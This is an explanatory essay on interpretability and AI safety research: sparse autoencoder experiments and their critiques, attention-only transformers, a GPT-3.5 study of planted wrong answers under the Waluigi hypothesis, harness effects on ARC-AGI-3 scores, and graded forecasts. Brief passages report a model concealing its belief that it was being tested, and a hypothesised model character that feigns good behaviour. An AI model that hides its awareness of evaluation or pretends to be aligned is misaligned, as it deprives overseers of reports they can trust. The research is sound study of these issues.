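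The dispute has since become more important because of *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that most neurons can now be understood directly, even in very large models. If so, researchers may not need a second network to interpret the first. But Templeton and colleagues found that 50 random neurons in Sonnet were much harder to interpret than 50 random features.

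### Clusters that anyone can see

In a later experiment, Huben tried using autoencoders to sort points on a plane into clusters, a problem where a person can check the answer by looking. If an autoencoder is good at finding the important things in unlabelled data, it should learn one feature per cluster.

He made four artificial datasets:

| Dataset | Clusters | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Basic Blobs | 5 | Round, at the corners of a square and inside it |
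| Blob Grid | 18 | Round, in a regular grid |
| Random Blobs | 10 | Ovals with random centres and proportions |
| Lollipops | 5 | Three round blobs, two of them with a thin stick attached |

An autoencoder can't do much with raw coordinates, because each feature measures only how far a point lies in one direction, and a cluster in the middle of the others isn't the furthest in any direction. Huben therefore drew 100 extra points from the same distribution as "anchors" and described every point p by its closeness to each anchor aᵢ:

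embedᵢ(p) = exp(−d(aᵢ, p)² / (2σ²V))

Here d is the ordinary distance, V is the variance of the anchors, and σ sets how far an anchor's influence reaches. At a distance of σ√V the value is 0.61, and at three times that distance it is 0.01. Each point becomes a list of 100 numbers, which the autoencoder has to reproduce. Most of these numbers are near zero if σ is small. Dividing by V keeps them the same when the whole picture is enlarged.

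The autoencoder had separate encoder and decoder weights and kept only the single most active feature for each point. That feature's number is the point's cluster. Huben also added a loss term to revive dead features. The term uses two averages over a batch of points, both weighted by reconstruction error: the average input x̄, and the average of what the reconstructions leave out, d̄. Each dead feature, with encoder weights e and decoder weights w, adds

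softplus(−x̄·e) + softplus(−d̄·w)

where softplus is a smooth version of ReLU. Lowering the first part makes the feature respond to badly reconstructed points, which probably belong to a cluster that has no feature yet. Lowering the second makes its output supply what was missing. Huben calls the method crude, but it almost eliminated dead features.

Training went through the same 1,000 points 500 times and took less than ten seconds on a laptop. Huben scored each run by the entropy of the true labels within each cluster, where 0 means no cluster mixes labels. He set the limit for a correct result at 0.1 by eye. With natural logarithms, a cluster scores about 0.1 when 2% of its points come from one other group.

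The typical run was almost perfect on Basic Blobs and Random Blobs. For Basic Blobs, 50 training points could be enough, including about four in the smallest cluster, in addition to the 100 anchors. On Blob Grid, the autoencoder got several clusters mostly right but confused others. On Lollipops, it separated the sticks from the round parts but put the boundary in the wrong place.

Huben made these runs easier by setting the number of features to the true number of clusters and the default σ to 2 divided by that number. He then tried to find the number from the data by adding features until the reconstruction error stopped falling much. For Basic Blobs, the error levelled off at five features, the correct number, but for the other three datasets it showed no visible change at the right number. Researchers have the same difficulty finding the right number of features for language models.

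A feature's decoder weights were largest on the anchors inside its cluster, as hoped, but its encoder weights were unexpectedly positive all over the plane. Huben first worked around this by assigning points with the decoder weights instead, which gave good results even on Blob Grid when he also used 1,000 anchors and a larger σ. In a later edit he reported an easy fix, a small weight decay, which steadily pulls weights towards zero. It had failed when he tried it before because he was also rescaling the encoder weights to a fixed length, which cancelled the effect. With the rescaling turned off, both sets of weights became readable. The puzzling encoder weights were therefore the result of a routine training choice, and someone studying a language model, with no picture to compare against, could easily mistake such an artefact for a fact about the model.

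The autoencoder remains unproven as a clustering method. Huben did not compare it with DBSCAN, a standard algorithm that groups points in dense regions, and he acknowledged that the anchors alone might explain its results. K-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of a fixed number of centres, would be another natural comparison because an autoencoder with one active feature works in much the same way.

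### Is the readability an illusion?

Huben wanted test cases like this partly because he worried that autoencoder features might only seem interpretable. Later researchers tested for this by removing things a real discovery should depend on.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A language model described each feature, then tried to use the description to tell correctly marked tokens from wrongly marked ones. In the larger models, up to 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for random and trained networks were similar. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where each occurrence of a word got a new random vector. A random network apparently preserves enough of the text for an autoencoder to find features such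 as "this particular word", which are easy to understand but involve nothing the network has learned.

The same study also found that in trained models, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect of abstract concepts, while in random models they kept responding to only one or a few. The automated scores separated trained from random models better when the models were small, such as Pythia-70M, one of the two models Huben's team used in 2023. In the board-game tests by Karvonen and colleagues, autoencoders on a random network recovered almost no information about the board. Heap and colleagues suggest that language may be unusual because its concepts are already sparse in the text.

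In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model and restricted what the autoencoder could learn instead. In one baseline they froze the decoder directions at random values, in another they froze the encoder, and in a third they kept each decoder direction within a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction. The baselines' best scores were close to those of ordinary autoencoders, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts.

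"Random" is too strong a word for the third baseline, which did best. The main tests used a model with 2,304 dimensions, where a random direction is almost at right angles to any given feature. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a cosine of about 0.6 with that feature, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, and the encoder was trained without restriction. The fully frozen versions did clearly worse on most tests. They explained about 0.6 of the variance instead of 0.85, and only about 30% of the features with a frozen encoder scored above 0.7 for interpretability. Still, a score of 0.90 is not much evidence for an autoencoder when a restricted one gets 0.87.

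Their test on artificial data is more damaging, because the true features are known. It used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. All four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them the most common ones. The interim report that Huben explained in 2023 found almost perfect recovery, but with only two features per dimension instead of 32. The fourth design, which allows a fixed number of active features per input, recovered 43%, and 99.9% when all features were equally common. Such a limit also gave the best result in the follow-up to Huben's Othello test. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how people evaluate autoencoders, not as a verdict on the method.

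In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team also published negative results for autoencoders on practical tasks. That December, the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly, and that it would measure its progress by experiment.

The best defence of the method is that some features have effects that a misleading label would not predict. When Templeton and colleagues pushed the code-error feature to a large negative value, Claude predicted the output that faulty code would have produced without its bug. They also built simple probes for a few concepts from the same handful of examples they had used to find the features. They could not interpret any of the probe directions, and most failed to steer the model as intended, even where the feature had worked. These are selected cases,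 so they show that an autoencoder can find something real but not how often it does. Researchers at Anthropic still use the method, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) calls autoencoders "a valuable tool".

Anthropic's interpretability team no longer treats a full decomposition of a model as its main goal. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explained on 3 December that the team now favours work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and usable results have become more urgent because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down and have misbehaved in ways that call for investigation. This change in priorities doesn't test whether any feature is real.

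A newer tool translates activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The text is already a description, so nobody has to guess a label from a feature's strongest examples. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested and didn't say so. But the training, like a sparse autoencoder's, rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't explicitly require the descriptions to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their audit findings with independent methods.

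## Other experiments and safety commentary: attention-only transformers, repeated wrong answers, and the code around a model

Autoencoders and the newer text-based tools use a second network to explain the first. Huben also tried rewriting a transformer's feedforward layers as attention, which needs no second network. Researchers at Anthropic had had most of their early success with small attention-only transformers, and had written that a fuller understanding would "require progress on MLP layers". Huben hoped that if he could turn feedforward layers into attention heads, the methods that worked on heads would cover the whole model.

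### A neuron as an attention head

An attention head gives a score to each position it can see. It turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the total. Then it adds up one value from each position, multiplied by the weights. Suppose a head sees only the current position, with score x, and a fixed extra token, with score 0. The weight on the current position is

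eˣ / (eˣ + 1) = sigmoid(x)

If the value at the current position is also x, and the value at the fixed token is 0, the head outputs x·sigmoid(x). This is the SiLU function, a smooth function similar to ReLU that some models use in their feedforward layers. For x = 2, the weight is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. For x = −2, the output is −0.24, where ReLU would give 0. Rescaling SiLU can bring it within about 0.02 of GeLU, the function used in GPT-3, or arbitrarily close to ReLU.

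A feedforward neuron reads a number x from the residual stream, applies the function and writes the result back. Huben's first construction used a separate attention layer for each step. For a model the size of GPT-3, this made the residual stream more than five times as wide, mostly to store the neurons' values between steps. He then noticed that a single attention head already reads, applies a nonlinear function and writes, so one layer could do all three steps, and the extra width fell to 17%.

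*Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads* (Huben and Morris, 2023) turned this into a set of theorems. A head in a language model normally attends to every earlier position, but these heads must attend only to their own position and the fixed token. The paper enforces this by giving each position its own marker in the residual stream and adding a huge number, Ω, to the scores of the permitted positions, which leaves almost no weight for the others. Ω = 1,000 was enough in Huben's demonstration code, which used small random matrices. For GPT-2, the paper calculates a safe value of about 1.6 billion, but its stated limits on the weights imply a value eight times as large. Even at 1.6 billion, standard single-precision numbers are 128 apart, so adding a score of 2 to Ω would leave Ω unchanged and the head would lose its input. A much smaller Ω may work in practice,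 but the paper's guarantee holds only for exact arithmetic.

The proof for a whole transformer also assumes that layer normalisation, which rescales each vector between layers, does not change the added coordinate. Standard layer normalisation averages over all the coordinates, so a real conversion would have to apply the normalisation only to the original coordinates.

The larger problem is that every neuron needs its own head. One reader estimated that GPT-2 Small would go from 12 heads per layer to about 3,000, too many to be useful on real models. GPT-3 would need 49,152 new heads in each layer on top of the existing 96. Huben agreed that the efficiency was at the level of "interesting trivia". GPT-3's feedforward layers are twice as large as its attention layers by parameter count but about 500 times as large by head count, so Huben and Morris suggest that feedforward layers may be hard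 to interpret simply because they are so much larger.

That explanation seems incomplete. Attention heads are relatively easy to study because researchers can see which words they take information from, but a converted head takes information only from its own position. Its attention weight is the neuron's activation in another form. A neuron that responds to both Korean text and academic citations becomes a head that responds to both, so the conversion leaves superposition unchanged. The result is better understood as showing what attention can compute. Huben and Morris conclude that an attention-only transformer could in principle match an ordinary one, but leave open whether it would be practical to train.

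### Wrong answers that lead to more wrong answers

Huben's other main experiment of 2023 looked only at a model's answers, not its internals. Language models learn to imitate text whether or not it is true, so a model that sees false statements might continue with more of them. Burns, Ye and colleagues had raised this possibility in 2022 and found that most models resisted it. Huben saw it as one case of a behavioural cascade, in which a behaviour in the model's context makes the model repeat it. The repetition then becomes part of the context, and eventually the model is locked into the behaviour.

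A toy model by Cleo Nardo, a LessWrong writer, shows how this could happen. A system starts out behaving typically and at each step has a 1% chance of switching permanently to unusual behaviour. The chance that it has switched after n steps is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% after 100 steps and over 99% after 500. This result depends on the switch being irreversible. If the system had a 10% chance of returning at each step, it would behave unusually only about 9% of the time in the long run (0.01/0.11).

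Nardo's "Waluigi" hypothesis would explain why the switch might be irreversible. It builds on simulator theory, which holds that a language model works by simulating characters who might have written the text. The model may assign some probability to both Luigi, who behaves well, and Waluigi, who is bad but may pretend to be good. Good behaviour is then no evidence for either character, but a bad act could only have come from Waluigi. Nardo concluded that a single line of dialogue could make the model collapse permanently into Waluigi.

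Huben preregistered a test, publishing the hypotheses, prompts and statistical analysis before collecting data. GPT-3.5 received a conversation in which between 0 and 10 easy two-option questions, such as "Apples are (red/blue)", had all been answered wrongly, and then had to answer a new one. Huben also varied one part of the instructions in ten ways. One version added nothing. Five told the model to answer correctly, to answer incorrectly, to be helpful, honest and harmless, to be consistent with its previous answers, or to choose between being a Luigi and a Waluigi. The other four told it that it had an IQ of 100, 150, 200 or 1,000, because Nardo had suggested that exaggerated flattery might make a collapse more likely. Huben ran 100 trials for each combination of instructions and number of wrong answers, except that with no wrong answers, each question was asked once per version of the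 instructions. The total was 10,650 responses.

The first account, *Research Report*, found almost no effect. Except when instructed to give wrong answers, the model was wrong at most 14% of the time. Even when it was told to be consistent, each planted error raised its error rate by less than one percentage point. Huben suggested that answering correctly might be a stable state that the model returns to after a mistake. But he was puzzled that it did worse than a person at detecting such an obvious pattern, and he listed the low error rates as a limitation, "perhaps an indication" that he had called the model incorrectly.

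OpenAI's interface labels each message in a conversation as coming from the system (the developer's instructions), the user, or the assistant (the model itself). Huben explained in *I was wrong, simulator theory is real* that his code had labelled the planted answers as system messages, so the model received them as strange instructions rather than as its own mistakes.

With the label corrected, the results fell into three groups:

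| Instructions | Wrong answers after planted errors |
|---|---|
| Answer incorrectly | Above 95% throughout |
| Be consistent; choose Luigi or Waluigi | Above 90% from four errors on |
| The other seven | Near zero up to two errors, then a steady rise to about 70% at ten |

Flattery made no significant difference to how strongly the errors acted.

The faulty run was a useful control. Both runs put the same false answers into the context, but the answers had a large effect only when they were labeled as the model's own. The effect therefore depends partly on who appears to have written them. Huben took this as support for simulator theory, though he accepted a reader's objection that his title claimed too much. Other readers pointed out that conventional accounts of language models predict the same result, and that GPT-3.5 had been heavily fine-tuned for conversation, so a model without that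 training might behave differently.

The gradual rise is also hard to reconcile with a literal choice between two characters. Suppose Waluigi is always wrong, Luigi is wrong 10% of the time, and the odds of Waluigi start at 1 to 1,000. Each wrong answer multiplies those odds by ten, so the probability of Waluigi rises from 9% after two errors to 91% after four. Most of Huben's prompts needed eight further errors to get from nearly zero to 70%. A mixture of many characters, or different starting odds for different questions, could produce a more gradual rise, but then a single line of dialogue would not be enough to cause the collapse.

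Preregistration kept Huben from choosing tests after seeing which ones gave a result, or adding models until one did. He put off trying GPT-4, which would have taken one changed line of code and about $50, because it wasn't in the plan. After fixing the bug, he could run the same tests on the new data. But preregistration couldn't guarantee that the code followed the plan. The first report describes the planted answers as assistant messages, as intended, so a reader could have found the error only in the code, which Huben had made public. Preregistration also doesn't correct for people looking harder for bugs when a result surprises them. Printing one complete conversation as the program sent it would probably have revealed the problem. Another warning sign was the model's failure to follow the instruction to be consistent with its earlier answers, since a model that does this may not be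 receiving them as its own. As with the Othello count, Huben published the correction and marked the original report.

The corrected study shows that errors in the context make further errors more likely, but it does not show a cascade, because each conversation ended after one new answer and Huben never fed that answer back to the model. The answers in the planted histories were also always wrong, and so obviously wrong that a model might reasonably treat them as part of a game with its own rules.

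Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested a more natural kind of mistake. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. If a model stayed 99% accurate on each turn, half of its runs would still be free of errors after about 69 turns. But Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

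To find out why, the team replaced the conversation history with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. They counted a new answer as correct if it added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so old mistakes could not carry over. At turn 100, models did somewhat worse than at the start even with a perfect history, an effect of length alone. They did worse still as the share of errors rose, and larger models were no less affected.

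This is better evidence for Huben's first hypothesis than his own data, because a slightly wrong sum doesn't suggest that the user wants wrong answers. But Sinha and colleagues also found that the effect disappeared in models that reason before they answer. The leading models now do this, so the GPT-3.5 figures are a poor guide to them, at least for slips in simple arithmetic. Neither study tested hostility or deception, which might spread differently.

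### The code around a model

Huben also concluded from the bug that a model's behaviour can depend on a detail of the code that calls it. He had already been arguing this, using the term "invocation" for the ordinary code that determines when to call a language model, what input to give it and what to do with the output. Even plain text generation needs such code, because the model only gives probabilities for the next token. Other code has to pick a token, add it to the text and call the model again. More elaborate code can give the model a calculator, have it check its work, or divide a task among several calls. Huben expected a model's abilities to depend partly on its invocation, just as people do better at mathematics with scratch paper.

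He listed four implications for safety. An AI system is more than its language model, so studying the model alone may miss something. Developers might make a system safer through the surrounding code, within limits. Safety evaluations should call a model in the most powerful way available, or they will underestimate what it can do. There may also be an "invocation overhang", meaning that capabilities could jump without new training or hardware if someone finds a better way to call existing models.

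The second of these is the least secure, because code that checks every action before carrying it out restrains only the system it is part of. Anyone else with access to the model can run the model without the check.

Readers replied that the idea was well known under other names, including scaffolding, amplification and "bureaucracies". One added that the Alignment Research Center, which was then testing models for dangerous abilities, had said it designed its evaluation with this in mind. "Invocation" did not catch on. Such code is now usually called a "harness", which The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* defines much as Huben defined "invocation".

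ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, gives an unusually clear measurement of how much the code matters. It puts a model into unfamiliar turn-based games without explaining the rules or the goal. In September 2026 the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two ways. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and compresses long conversations. The scores are in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

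| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The model did far better with the adapted setup and no extra reasoning than with the standard setup and maximum reasoning. The adapted runs also cost less at every reasoning level. In November, the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with the adapted setup and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize's figures in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A better model could therefore improve only on the standard setup's score.

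This strongly supports Huben's claim that capabilities depend on the invocation, but the gap arose because the standard setup discarded reasoning that the model had learned to rely on. In July OpenAI had complained that this setup threw away the reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* explains that the company trains its models with their earlier reasoning kept in the conversation, and runs them that way in its products. ARC Prize replied that it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep the comparison fair, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

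Both positions are reasonable for different purposes. Comparing models from several companies requires a common setup, but someone assessing danger needs to know what the model can do at its best, as Huben argued, and would have been badly misled by 62.7%. ARC Prize now publishes both numbers and has also tried a third setup, in which Astra could run code. The model wrote its own tools for each game, such as a maze solver and a program to predict the movements of patrols, and ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

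The Next Web's headline goes too far in crediting the harness instead of the model. On ARC Prize's official setup, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% two months later, a difference that a better harness can't explain.

The gap is also not a good example of an overhang, because OpenAI's customers already had the better setup. Switching to it raised the benchmark score without giving anyone a new capability. The size of the real overhang is still unclear. In a LessWrong discussion of *We are likely in an AI overhang, and this is bad*, one participant guessed that it had shrunk or stayed the same since GPT-4, because reinforcement learning now trains models to use the abilities they have. They thought messy real-world tasks, where success is hard to check, might be an exception.

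### Seven forecasts for 2023

Huben also published forecasts in March 2023 about how AI products would develop, and graded them that December in *Rating my AI predictions*. Six of the seven that had resolved by then were right. For example, he had given a 70% chance that ChatGPT would be able to generate images by the end of the year, and a 90% chance that no product would make purchases on a user's behalf.

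The forecast that failed gave a 90% chance that every public language model accepting audio would first convert it to text, but Google's Gemini did not. Huben believed he had written "all" while thinking "most", so that one company trying something feasible was enough to prove him wrong.

His Brier score was 0.1575. This is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting 1 for true and 0 for false, so lower is better and always answering 50% gives 0.25. The audio forecast contributed (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, almost three quarters of the sum of the squared differences. Huben also concluded that he had otherwise been too cautious, since everything else came true. His forecasts hardly support that, because his seven probabilities add up to 5.75, so he should have expected about six correct forecasts, the number he got.

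With so few forecasts, the score also depends on how he judged each one. He had given a 90% chance that no major lab would announce a production-ready language model that could handle video. Google presented Gemini as able to do this, but Huben did not count it because Google confirmed that it had made the demonstration from still images and text prompts. If he had counted it, his score would have been 0.27, slightly worse than if he had answered 50% every time.
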